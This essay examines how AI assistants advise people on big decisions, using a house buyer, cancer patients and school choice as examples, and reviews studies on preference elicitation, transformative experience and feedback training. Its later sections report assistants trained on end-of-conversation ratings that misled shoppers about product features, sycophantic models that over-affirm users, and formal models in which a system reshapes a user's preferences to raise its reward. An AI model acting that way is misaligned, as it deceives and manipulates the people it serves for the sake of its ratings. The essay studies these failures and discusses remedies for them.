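A useful question can still do harm by making the person less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people each use an AI assistant to make three everyday decisions from a set of six, which included renting a flat in Chicago and buying a car. For half the participants, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before each recommendation. Two of each person's three recommendations broke a stated requirement, for example by allowing two weeks to install a lock that had to be in place within one week.

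| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Sound recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied with the assistant and felt that it understood them better. This was partly reasonable, because its recommendations followed the preferences they had just given. But following those preferences did not justify breaking the requirements. People were also more likely to accept a faulty recommendation when the fault was in a part of the decision they had discussed (60%) than in a part they hadn't (43%).

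So if the assistant asks the home buyer about gardens and then recommends a house with a lovely one, she may not notice that the garden is too steep for her father. The assistant could reduce this risk by listing her firm requirements beside each recommendation and noting which ones the house meets. Zheng and colleagues did not test such a list, and people may skim it too.

Asking a question can also create the preference it seems to reveal, but the value-of-information calculation assumes that w exists before the assistant asks. Li and colleagues tested for this effect by comparing people whom GPT-4 had questioned with people who had written a paragraph, and found no shift in their later answers. But they compared groups, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. People probably also have firmer views about which articles they like than about what price they would put on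 ten minutes' driving.

The order of the questions matters too. Chajewska and colleagues cite evidence that the value a person finally gives an outcome depends on the order in which an interviewer varies the odds. The buyer might name a higher figure for w if the assistant started at $500 and worked down than if it started at $10 and worked up. The assistant could try both directions on different days and treat any difference as part of its uncertainty. Asking twice takes more of her time, so it is worthwhile only when the difference could change which house she should buy.

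Tired people may give careless answers just to finish. Dong and colleagues treat every question as equally burdensome, but the twentieth probably burdens the buyer more than the second. They also warn that questions can draw out sensitive information, and they want users to be free to decline. Before asking about the buyer's father's health, the assistant could explain that two of the five houses have no ground-floor bedroom. She can then say that she needs one without explaining why.

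### What decision aids add

Many clinics use decision aids, which set out the options and usually help patients think about which results matter most to them. The 2024 Cochrane review by Dawn Stacey and colleagues, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, covers 209 randomised trials with more than 100,000 participants. Compared with usual care, the aids raised patients' knowledge scores by about 12 points out of 100. In the trials that measured it, patients who used an aid were about 75% more likely to make an informed choice that matched their values.

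There is strong evidence that decision aids help people understand their options. There is also good evidence that the aids help people make choices that match their values, but it is harder to interpret because researchers have to measure those values by asking people about them. An aid that encourages patients to think about side effects may change how much they care about side effects as well as what they choose.

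Evidence on what happens later is much weaker. The trials that measured regret found no clear difference, and the aids' effects on patients' health and on whether patients stick to their choices remain uncertain.

There is no comparable body of trials for choosing homes or schools. The one-page list of test scores in Charlotte-Mecklenburg was a simple decision aid, but sorting schools by a single measure also suggested what parents ought to care about. A fuller aid might show travel time, the subjects offered and the school's effect on its students, and let parents sort by any of them.

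An aid could describe the same trade-off to the home buyer in several ways. Saving ten minutes each way on 220 working days saves about 73 hours a year. The nearer house costs $1,200 more a year, so she would pay about $16 for each hour saved. She may find it easier to judge whether an hour at home is worth $16 than whether a shorter commute is worth $100 a month.

Some facts are easier to learn by experience than by reading. The buyer could view each house twice, once at the weekend and once on a weekday evening, and drive from it to the office at eight in the morning. A parent could visit a school on an ordinary day as well as its open day. Renting near the distant house for a few months would show the buyer more, including what the drive is like in winter.

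Trials also have limits. In a single week, she might meet unusual roadworks or enjoy the drive because it is new. A holiday let in the right suburb would show her the traffic but not what it is like to maintain a large house. She should choose a trial that tests what she is unsure about, even if another would be more pleasant.

### When waiting is better

A trial takes time, and she may lose a house while she conducts it. Suppose the farther house will stay on the market but the nearer one might sell during her week of trial drives. If she buys the nearer house now, her expected gain over the farther one is $33 a month. If she does the drives first and both houses are still available, her expected gain rises to about $45, because she will sometimes discover that the farther house is better. If the nearer house sells in the meantime, she gains nothing. With p as the chance that it sells, waiting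 is better when:

(1 − p) × 45 > 33

This holds if p is below about one in four. In a slow market she should do the drives, and in a fast one she should probably make an offer. The calculation leaves out the cost of the drives and the chance that another good house will appear.

An estate agent who says another buyer is about to make an offer is telling her that p is high, and may say so whether or not it's true. The assistant could check how long similar houses have taken to sell before treating that claim as a reason to rush her.

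The buyer can often choose one option while keeping another open. She could make her offer conditional on a survey, or choose a mortgage that she can repay early without a penalty. Families may be able to accept a place at one school while staying on the waiting list for another. These arrangements are most valuable when the buyer expects to learn something soon. If she would know no more in six months than she does now, waiting only adds rent and another move.

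Waiting is sometimes riskier than acting. A man with benign prostate disease can often postpone surgery, but he can't undo it. For someone with operable lung cancer, delay may allow the tumour to spread until surgery is no longer possible. An assistant that automatically advised people to take their time would help the first patient but could seriously harm the second. It should find out what each person would lose by waiting, which for patients usually means asking a doctor.

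### Whether to recommend, and when to refer

Shahidi and colleagues argue that AI agents must learn when to act by themselves and when to defer to the person they serve. An assistant can still help when it defers. If the choice depends on something the buyer hasn't settled, the assistant can leave that value judgement to her, present the houses without ranking them, and explain what would favour each. For example, it could do the arithmetic and tell her that the nearer house is better if she values an extra hour at home at more than $16, and the farther one is better if she doesn't.

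Even an unranked list may influence her, because some house has to come first. The assistant can reduce that influence by changing the order when she looks again. It should also drop houses that are worse in every way she cares about, since they would only waste her time.

People differ in how much direction they want. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 52 people who had donated their chat histories how an AI should respond to subjective personal questions. Of these, 24 wanted an equal balance of direction and support for their own judgement, 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion, and 6 leaned towards being told what to do. They had just seen a report on how often they asked AI for judgements and decisions, which surprised many of them and may have made them favour independence. One participant tended to let AI decide when under stress or facing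 big decisions, so people may want the most direction when a mistake would harm them most.

A tentative recommendation can reveal what a user wants, much as a question can. Cheng and colleagues describe research showing that people's feelings about the result of a coin toss reflect what they already preferred. If the assistant suggests the nearer of two houses and the buyer feels disappointed, she has learned something that a rating scale might not have shown. This works only if she feels free to disagree. A confident recommendation from a system that seems to know her well could discourage her from noticing her reaction.

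When the assistant lacks a fact that a professional can establish, it should refer her to one. A surveyor can inspect the roof, and a lawyer can check whether the neighbours have a right of way across the garden. By the same value-of-information reasoning, a $600 survey is worthwhile if it has a 5% chance of revealing a fault that would otherwise cost her $20,000 (an expected saving of $1,000).

Professionals are less reliable about what the user wants. Mulley and colleagues found that doctors often misjudged their patients' priorities, and Barr and colleagues describe some mortgage brokers who had a financial reason to give bad advice. The assistant should therefore send the user to professionals with specific questions, and ask how the adviser earns money.

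An assistant that refers a user elsewhere or refuses to choose may be doing so to avoid blame. The staff in Charlotte-Mecklenburg who told parents that the best school depended on the child were probably right, but they left those parents without the test scores they needed. A neutral answer also leaves more influence to people with a stake in the decision, such as an agent selling a house.

Withholding a recommendation has a cost even when the assistant is quite unsure. On its current estimate, the nearer house is worth an average of $33 a month more to the buyer than the farther one. If she would otherwise toss a coin between them, not recommending the nearer house costs her half of that, or about $17 a month. That is slightly more than she would gain from learning w exactly. The cost is lower if she knows things about herself that the assistant doesn't, but then she can hear the recommendation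 and reject it.

This argument is strongest when the person has asked for advice, the assistant has no stake in the outcome, and it gives its reasons. It is weaker when the person is likely to obey without checking, as some of Zheng and colleagues' participants seem to have done. An assistant could address much of that concern by making its recommendation easy to challenge. For the two houses, it could say that it would choose the nearer one, that there is about a one in three chance this is wrong, and that the best way to find out would be to drive from the other house for a week.

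## What if the choice changes what the person wants?

A week of trial drives would help the home buyer predict how she will feel about the journey, as long as she keeps judging it by much the same standards. But some choices change those standards. Suppose she is also considering a house in a small religious community in the countryside, where neighbours eat together, share childcare and rarely go into the city. She values her privacy and her career, and expects to find the place stifling. After five years there, she might care less about both and be happy. An assistant trying to work out what she wants would have to choose between her current preferences and those she might develop there, and its advice could affect whether she develops them.

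A patient with cancer of the larynx may face the same difficulty when choosing between surgery for a longer life and radiation to save her voice. Patients often adapt to a lasting disability, and some also come to care about different things.

### Big decisions

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, in *Big Decisions* (2006), compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for the very small or the very large. Decision theory can't help someone choose between two identical cans of soup, because she has no reason to prefer either. It also fails at the other extreme, for decisions that change the values a person would use to judge them. Ullmann-Margalit calls these "core-affecting", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*. They are also hard or impossible to undo.

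One of her examples is a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become boring, as all his friends had. Eventually he had a child and became boring, as he had feared, but he was happy. She asks how anyone could assess whether he chose correctly, since the man before and the man after would give different answers.

She advises acting reasonably rather than looking for the best option, by taking small, reversible steps. A couple might live together before they marry. The home buyer could rent in the community for a summer, though a stay long enough to show her what life there is like might also begin to change her. The patient could spend a week without speaking, but she would know her voice was coming back.

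### What she can't know beforehand

In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2015) adds a problem about knowledge. She argues that people deciding whether to have a child can't estimate the value of being a parent by imagining what it would be like, though this is how they usually do it. Standard decision theory depends on such estimates because it tells a person to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and take the option with the highest total.

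Paul's argument uses a thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows every scientific fact about colour, but she doesn't know what seeing red is like until she leaves the room, so she can't know beforehand whether she will find it joyful or frightening. Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches a person something they could learn only by having it. It is *personally transformative* if it also changes what it is like to be that person, perhaps by replacing their core preferences. Paul thinks that, for most people, having a first child is transformative in both ways.

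More cautious decision rules don't avoid the problem. A person could choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but she would still need to know how bad each worst outcome would be. Paul concludes that a person can't rationally choose either to have a child or to remain childless based on what she imagines it would be like. The argument doesn't apply to someone who decides on other grounds.

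This is awkward for an assistant that aims at the buyer's considered preference about the community. If Paul is right, she can become fully informed only by living there, and by then she may want something else.

Some philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little people can know about an experience before they have it. A woman who helped raise a much younger brother has some idea of what parenthood is like, and most adults know what it is to be short of sleep or money. Paul replies that if someone already knows enough, the experience is not transformative for them. That seems right, and it means an assistant can't tell from the type of decision alone whether the experience would be transformative. The buyer would know more about what to expect from the religious community if she had grown up in one.

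### Asking people who have been through it

In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015), the philosopher Elizabeth Harman replies that a woman who can't imagine motherhood can still rely on what mothers tell her about its value. Other philosophers support this reply with the example of a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience, so it would be sensible to look even though nobody can describe the experience.

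According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul has two answers. The first is that someone who relies on testimony is no longer choosing based on what the experience will be like. The second is that she isn't choosing authentically, because she has borrowed other people's values instead of assigning her own. But the patient with cancer may care much more about choosing well than about using her own imagination to decide. If radiation gave her little chance of surviving, she could reasonably choose surgery without knowing exactly what life without her voice would be like.

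The philosopher Sarah Moss raises a better objection, which is that an average across a whole group may not apply to a particular person in it. Suppose that half of the women who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who might decline one can't conclude that she has an even chance of finding the birth miraculous. Similarly, a patient who sings for a living can't assume that the average report from people who have lost their voices applies to her.

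The buyer would need to speak to people who left the community as well as those who stayed. Even then, those who stayed would be judging it by values they may have acquired there. She can learn from them that she would probably be content, but she also has to decide whether she wants to become someone who would be content with that life.

### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's own solution is for the person to ask whether she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she will become, rather than whether she will enjoy it. She already has a preference about making that discovery, so she can act on it rationally.

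This is almost no help to the patient. Hardly anyone would give up their voice out of curiosity, and if both treatments would change the patient's life, both would lead to discoveries. The philosopher Agnes Callard objects that a wish to discover things gives a person no way to value one discovery above another.

The approach suits the buyer better because she may be curious about communal life, and she could leave if she disliked it. However, her husband and father would also have to live with the results. Callard's alternative is *aspiration*, in which a person acts on a value she is only beginning to grasp, like a beginner who wants to learn to appreciate wine. An assistant could ask the buyer whether she admires the people in the community and would like to be more like them. If so, she has a reason to move that she can recognise before her values change.

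### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives the example of Aneri, who is choosing between training as a police officer and working in conservation. Given her current values, she would find police work frustrating because it leaves little room for self-direction. But people tend to take on values that suit their jobs. If hers changed in the usual way, police work would suit her new values slightly better than conservation suits her present ones.

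Pettigrew's proposal is to treat a person as a group of selves with different values, and to combine their values much as a society might combine those of its citizens. In a simple version:

value of an option = sum over her selves of (weight of that self × how that self rates the option)

Suppose the buyer rates city life 6 out of 10 and communal life 4. If she moves, she will come to rate communal life 8, and if she stays, she will go on rating city life 6. Giving her present self a weight of v and her later self a weight of 1 − v, the two options score:

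moving = 4v + 8(1 − v)

staying = 6v + 6(1 − v) = 6

Moving is better if v is below one half. The two of them could agree on every fact about the community and still disagree about whether she should move, because they weighted her present self differently.

The ratings also have to be comparable. Her later 8 might mean less than an 8 does now, for instance if communal life had lowered her expectations. If it equaled 6.5 on her present scale, moving would be better only if v were below 0.2. Paul doubts that anyone can make such comparisons well, and also objects that the method treats a person's future selves as though they were other people.

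Some people would give certain future selves no weight. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears that it will change him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist. The buyer might feel the same about a version of herself who had given up her career to live by the community's rules.

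The cancer patient's present self may dread losing her voice much more than her later self will mind having lost it. Surgery may also give her more years, and if each year counts as a separate self, those extra years reduce her present self's share of the weight. Past selves matter most when illness has already changed the patient. Someone with dementia may have written years ago that she would refuse treatment, yet now seem content. Even predicting her earlier wishes perfectly would not settle how much weight they should have.

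Pettigrew's method is useful because it makes the disagreement precise, but an assistant that picked the weights would be making the decision for the buyer. It could instead tell her that the answer depends on whether her present values get more or less than half the weight.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

Being glad about a choice afterwards doesn't always mean it was the right one. People often reason that they should do something because they will be glad they did it. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines when this reasoning works. It works when Harman is choosing between going to the cinema and working on a philosophy paper, but not when a fourteen-year-old is thinking of having a baby. The girl should wait, even though she would love the child and be glad that it existed.

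The girl can be glad later without being mistaken. She could know that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer the life with her child in it. Harman argues that this preference is reasonable only because she loves the child, and before conceiving she has no child to love. So the fact that a preference will be reasonable later doesn't make it reasonable now.

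If the girl waits, she will probably also be glad she did, because she will love the child she has in her twenties. Choosing whichever option would make a person more glad doesn't solve the problem. Harman imagines a mother of four who is barely managing and knows that a fifth child would make the whole family worse off. If she had the child, she would be intensely glad, but if she didn't, she would be only mildly glad to have been prudent.

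Harman's most disputed example concerns parents who could give a deaf baby a cochlear implant. If they refuse, they will love the deaf adult their child becomes and be glad they refused. Harman thinks they should still choose the implant, because deafness limits a person's life. Some disability advocates answer that being deaf is different from being hearing, but not worse. The main argument doesn't depend on who is right, since the parents' later gladness would be a poor reason to refuse.

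In Harman's view, expected gladness is good evidence when it comes from something that already makes the option better. If the patient would be glad of surgery because it gave her more years with her daughter, she has reason to choose it now. Her gladness would be much weaker evidence if it came from no longer being able to identify with the person she would have been if she had kept her voice. The buyer will probably be glad whichever home she chooses, since she would grow attached to her neighbours in the community or to her colleagues in the city. An assistant that recommended whatever people would be most glad to have done would favour choices that create strong attachments, whether or not those choices were wise.

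### When the assistant changes what she wants

So far, the change has come from the choice itself, but an assistant's advice can also change what someone wants, as its questions can. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this problem mathematically. In their model, a person has a "cognitive state" θ (theta), which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. At each step t, the system takes an action a in a situation s, and the action can change both the situation and θ. A reward function R says how good the person in a given state thinks each step is. The system maximises a total:

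total = sum over steps of R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

The formula is incomplete until somebody decides which θ to use. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he would hate this, so the first step scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores every further step at +100. If the system uses whatever preferences Bob has at each moment, turning him into a conspiracy theorist gives a positive total from the third step onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of simple cases, a system that plans far enough ahead will choose to influence a person if doing so raises the average reward she can eventually get.

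Using only Bob's initial preferences can go wrong too. If he already believed in conspiracy theories when the system learned what he wanted, it would keep him believing in them, and convince him again if he changed his mind. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

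Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences count.

| Whose preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Hers at each moment | The system changes her early so that later steps score higher |
| Hers at the end | It can win her over by any means, since her earlier objections don't count |
| Hers at the start | It holds her to them, or pushes her into a life she will dislike |
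| Those she would have had without the system | It can't help her improve on them, and may still influence her |
| Hers at each moment, if they develop as they would have without the system | It often does nothing |
| Hers at the next step only | It plans poorly and may offer clickbait |
| One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it may still lead her away from it |
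| Every set she could come to have, all of which must find the system at least as good as no system | It often does nothing |

An assistant that aims at the buyer's considered preference follows the seventh answer, so its designers must decide what counts as good reflection. If it aimed instead at her final satisfaction, it could succeed either by finding her a suitable house or by praising whichever house she bought. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may learn that soothing her worries about her health, which really does leave her satisfied, works better than encouraging her to eat vegetables.

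These toy examples prove that each answer can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. They also assume that the system knows everyone's possible preferences. This makes the results more worrying, because a real system would have the same problem and would also be uncertain about those preferences. The comparison with "no system" is harder to apply than it looks, because without the assistant the buyer would be using a listings site that also influences her.

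The last answer in the table is too strict to be a complete rule, but it is a useful check. Telling the buyer how long the drive takes would probably pass, because any version of her would want to know, but sending her a stream of stories about happy families in the community would not.

Thaler and Sunstein's test is that gentle steering should make people better off, as judged by themselves. Pettigrew raises a similar problem with this test, which is that people may approve of the steering afterwards only because it changed their values. He would instead judge the steering by the weighted values of all the person's selves. Farbod Akhlaghi argues for a moral duty not to interfere when people choose a transformative experience to discover who they will become. The buyer has asked for help, so saying nothing would be a strange way to respect her. But Akhlaghi's argument is a good reason for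 the assistant not to steer her towards one future self without telling her.

The assistant can also ask the buyer what she thinks of the change itself. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to value it slightly less, and could do so by spending more time with a light-hearted friend. The man who feared becoming boring, by contrast, did not want to change. If the buyer would like to become more sociable, an assistant that helps her do so serves a wish she has now. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly express such wishes.

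### Which choices have this structure?

The researcher Shahar Hechtlinger lists moving to another country, making a big career change and becoming a parent as decisions that can change what it is like to be a person (Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Shahar Hechtlinger*). Buying a house is usually less drastic. One way to tell the difference is to imagine showing the buyer a perfectly accurate film of her next ten years in each home. If she is choosing between two suburban houses, she should then be able to decide, or see that either would do. She may get used to a longer drive without changing her mind about what matters in life, so her problem is mainly uncertainty, and better evidence would help.

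The film would not settle whether she should join the religious community. It might show her a contented woman whom she doesn't want to become. Even after learning everything she could about the outcome, she would still have to decide whether to rely on her present judgement or that of the woman in the film.

Most of the medical choices considered so far are closer to the example of the suburban houses. A man deciding about prostate surgery mainly needs to know how likely the side effects are and how much they would bother him. Losing a voice falls in between. One patient may find it a serious loss but keep the same values, while another, whose work and friendships depend on speaking, may find that it changes what she lives for. The assistant should ask about the patient's life before assuming either.

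School choice is unusual because it changes the child more than the parents. A Romanian teenager who studies agriculture for four years may come to care about different things from one who studies mathematics, and each may be glad of the choice. The parents' stated preferences can't settle which of those people the child should become, so an assistant advising the family should also ask what the child wants.

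## How can an assistant be trained and judged when outcomes rarely come back?

Once an assistant's designers have settled whose preferences it should serve, they still have to teach it which advice serves those preferences, and they will seldom hear how the advice turned out. The home buyer ends the conversation, buys a house some months later, and learns over the following years what the drive is like. By then the company has probably replaced the model that advised her.

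The company does have the buyer's opinion at the end of the conversation. Developers commonly use opinions like this to train assistants, through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People rate or compare an assistant's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developers adjust the assistant to give answers the second model scores highly. This can work well when a rater can check an answer immediately, as with a translation. But the value of advice about a house depends on what happens after the buyer acts on it, so her rating is partly a guess about the future.

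### Why hopeful advice gets high ratings

The assistant's words can change that guess. Suppose the buyer rates advice by how happy she expects to be in the house, out of 10. One house would really be a 7 for her and another a 6. If the assistant describes the better house honestly, she expects a 7. If it describes the worse one by dwelling on the garden and leaving out the traffic, she expects an 8. Training on her ratings would favour the misleading description, even if nobody at the company intended that, because training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common.

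Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe the problem mathematically. They define the utility of advice as the sum of everything that follows from it:

utility = sum over t of γ^t × r(s_t, a_t; θ)

This resembles the total in Carroll and colleagues' model, with r as the reward function and θ as the buyer's preferences, but here a_t is her own action. The number γ (gamma) is below one and gives later moments less weight. Nobody knows this sum when the conversation ends, so it has to be estimated, and there are two ways to do so:

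foresight value = expected utility, given what she believes after the conversation

hindsight value = expected utility, given what a simulator predicts

A rating at the end of a conversation measures the foresight value, meaning how well the user expects the decision to turn out. An assistant can raise the rating by giving better advice or by making the user more optimistic, and optimism is often easier to produce.

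### Rating a simulated outcome

Liang and colleagues address this problem by showing the rater an outcome first. After the conversation, the user decides what to buy, a language model simulates what happens next, and the rater then judges the advice. A judgement made after learning a real or simulated outcome is a *hindsight rating*.

The simulator is given the facts about the product and the user's decision, but not what the assistant said, so a false claim that raises a buyer's hopes can't improve how the house turns out in the simulation. If the assistant invents a ground-floor bedroom and she buys the house, the simulation ends with her father having to climb stairs, and the rating falls. Liang and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to mislead even when the simulator is inaccurate, because what the assistant tells the user can't influence the simulator's errors. The protection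 is not quite complete, since the rater also considers the conversation and may give a higher rating if the assistant was charming.

They tested the method on small models from Meta's openly available Llama family. In the main test, the models acted as assistants to simulated shoppers. Each shopper needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and could buy one of three products or nothing. Only the assistant could see the full list of features. A shopper who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought a product without the needed feature scored −1. A shopper who got the feature scored up to 1, with a higher score the closer the price was to that of the cheapest suitable product. A larger Llama model played the shopper, the simulator and the rater.

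Training on immediate ratings pushed one model's ratings almost to the maximum, while its shoppers' average score fell to −0.71, worse than if they had bought nothing. In one case the assistant said that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. Training on hindsight ratings instead gave an average score of +0.18, or +0.12 when the small model served as its own simulator, although it predicted outcomes less accurately.

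Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with an assistant trained on either immediate ratings or hindsight ratings. Participants rated the assistant after deciding what to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again. Buyers could also return the product, and a return counted as regret.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
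|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A company comparing the two assistants by their immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between them. For the assistant trained on hindsight ratings, people who gave higher immediate ratings tended to have done better, but for the other assistant, immediate ratings were not significantly related to how well people did.

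### From a television to a house

The researchers in this study gave participants their requirement, and a single fact settled whether a product met it. Some of a house buyer's requirements are similar, such as a ground-floor bedroom and a limit on her monthly payments. A simulator could check both, so hindsight training should make an assistant more honest about them. The honesty may also spread to other subjects. After training only on shopping, one model's accuracy on a question-answering test for made-up facts rose from 41% to 52%, while ordinary training lowered it to 38%.

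Most of what makes a house good or bad for her is not on any list of requirements, but the simulator would have to account for it. Suppose the nearer house would be a 7 for her and the distant one a 6, but the simulator ignores how tired she will be after driving home in winter and scores the distant house 8. The trained assistant would have no reason to lie, so it would describe both houses truthfully but still recommend the distant one. Liang and colleagues show that the assistant can't exploit the simulator's errors through what it says, but training will still favour whatever the simulator overrates.

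A simulator built from past buyers' reports would reproduce the biases in those reports, including owners' tendency to approve of what they bought. The method also takes the buyer's preferences, θ, as given, so if the assistant talked her into caring about handsome kitchens, she might rate the simulated outcome highly for that reason.

The simulation may also have to run far ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that a longer simulation brings ratings closer to the true utility, with each extra step multiplying the largest possible remaining error by γ, a number below 1. For a television, one step is nearly enough. For a house, suppose each step is a year and γ is 0.95. After three simulated years, the remaining error could still be up to 86% of the largest possible difference between two pieces of advice (0.95³). Getting it below half would take 14 years. These are worst-case figures, and the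 actual error may be smaller because the first winter gives some evidence about the tenth. Still, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long, complicated consequences will need more than a simple query to a simulator.

Simulated users can also respond unrealistically. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) tested whether language models could play students with a particular misunderstanding. A real student should respond more to feedback that addresses the misunderstanding than to unrelated feedback. The models responded about equally to both, and more capable models tended to solve the problem afresh instead of staying in character. A model playing a home buyer who underestimates the drive might likewise drop her mistake too readily, and training would then teach the assistant that briefly mentioning the traffic is enough.

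Developers can improve a simulated user by comparing it with the real one. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026), language models play a user from a written profile. Judges compare the output with what the real user said and describe the errors, and another model rewrites the profile to correct them. This could make a simulated home buyer talk more like the real one, but developers can't use it to check how the buyer would feel after three years in a house, because no record of that exists.

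### What people do after getting advice

Researchers can follow up with people after they receive advice instead of simulating the outcomes. The largest such trial comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. About 95% returned two to three weeks later.

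Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had received suggestions about their hobbies. Giving the model personal information about the user raised the first figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. People didn't seem to be more careful when more was at stake. Luettgau and colleagues used AI graders to estimate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the advice was, and over 60% of people followed even the high-stakes advice.

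These figures are self-reported. Some participants may have thought the researchers expected them to follow the advice and so said they had, and others may have already been planning to do what it recommended. Most participants also raised fairly low-stakes problems, so the trial offers little direct evidence about decisions as large as buying a house.

The advice produced no lasting gain in well-being. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who had followed advice felt better than those who hadn't, but this was just as true in the hobby group, so people who are ready to change something may both follow advice and feel better. The trial had no group that went without a conversation, so it can't show whether the advice was better than none.

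Two to three weeks is long enough to find out whether people act on advice and whether a change in mood lasts. It could also reveal some quick harms, but Luettgau and colleagues found none that differed between the groups. In each group, about 6 to 8% of people got noticeably worse on short tests for depression or anxiety.

A follow-up after three weeks is too early to show whether someone should have changed jobs. In Levitt's coin-toss experiment, people who made an important change because of the coin toss were no happier after two months but clearly happier after six. A three-week follow-up would have missed this benefit. A home buyer might not have finished the survey and the mortgage application in three weeks.

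### Trials of newer models

Researchers have since run trials with newer models, but none has followed people for longer than three weeks. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 992 people talk to an AI model about relationships every day for five days. For some, the model drew on earlier conversations or a personal survey. How competent, useful and close to them people felt the AI was depended more on repeated use than on this personal information. The trial measured things like closeness, reliance and what people disclosed, none of which shows whether the advice was good for them.

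*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured behaviour directly. Participants decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, knowing that the researchers would carry out the winner's decision. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some received no advice. Participants found the AI far more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

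This is a reason to be cautious about the 75% figure, because people can think highly of advice that doesn't change what they do. However, participants usually had an amount in mind beforehand, and someone who has no idea how to choose between two mortgages may be easier to influence. The averages could also be equal because people moved in opposite directions and the changes cancelled out.

The same experiment shows a problem with testing a model on its own. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to the charity in 20 out of 20 attempts. When it advised participants, it suggested about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers did. Maier and colleagues think it was accommodating the participants. So a developer who asks an assistant which of two houses is better may get a different answer from the one a hopeful buyer gets.

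### Advice that agrees too much

End-of-conversation ratings can also reward agreement, which researchers call *sycophancy* when it is excessive. The computer scientist Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on personal dilemmas in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), which *Science* published in 2026. The models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than people did, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*.

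More than 2,400 participants then discussed a conflict with either an agreeable model or a less agreeable one. The agreeable model left people more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Participants rated the two models equally objective, so they apparently didn't notice that the agreeable model was biased in their favor.

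Maier and colleagues object that most of the human answers in this comparison came from Reddit, where people tend to be argumentative. In their own experiment, the human advisers were ordinary participants given much the same instructions as the AI. The AI still affirmed what the person planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. Using Reddit may have exaggerated the gap, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it.

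Agreeable advice can do harm that a user doesn't connect with it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with an AI every other day. Those with an agreeable AI felt better after each conversation than those with a neutral one, and were more inclined to act on its advice. But they ended up slightly less satisfied with their contact with other people, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. In a separate study, 500 people tried an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 55% chose to continue with the agreeable one. If developers follow that preference, they will build the kind of AI that left people slightly less satisfied with their contact with others.

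Companies can also look for excessive agreement in real conversations. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined a sample of a million conversations with its assistant, Claude, and found that about 6% asked for personal guidance. Over half of those concerned health or careers. An automated grader checked whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position under pressure, gave only deserved praise and spoke frankly. It found excessive agreement in 9% of guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't.

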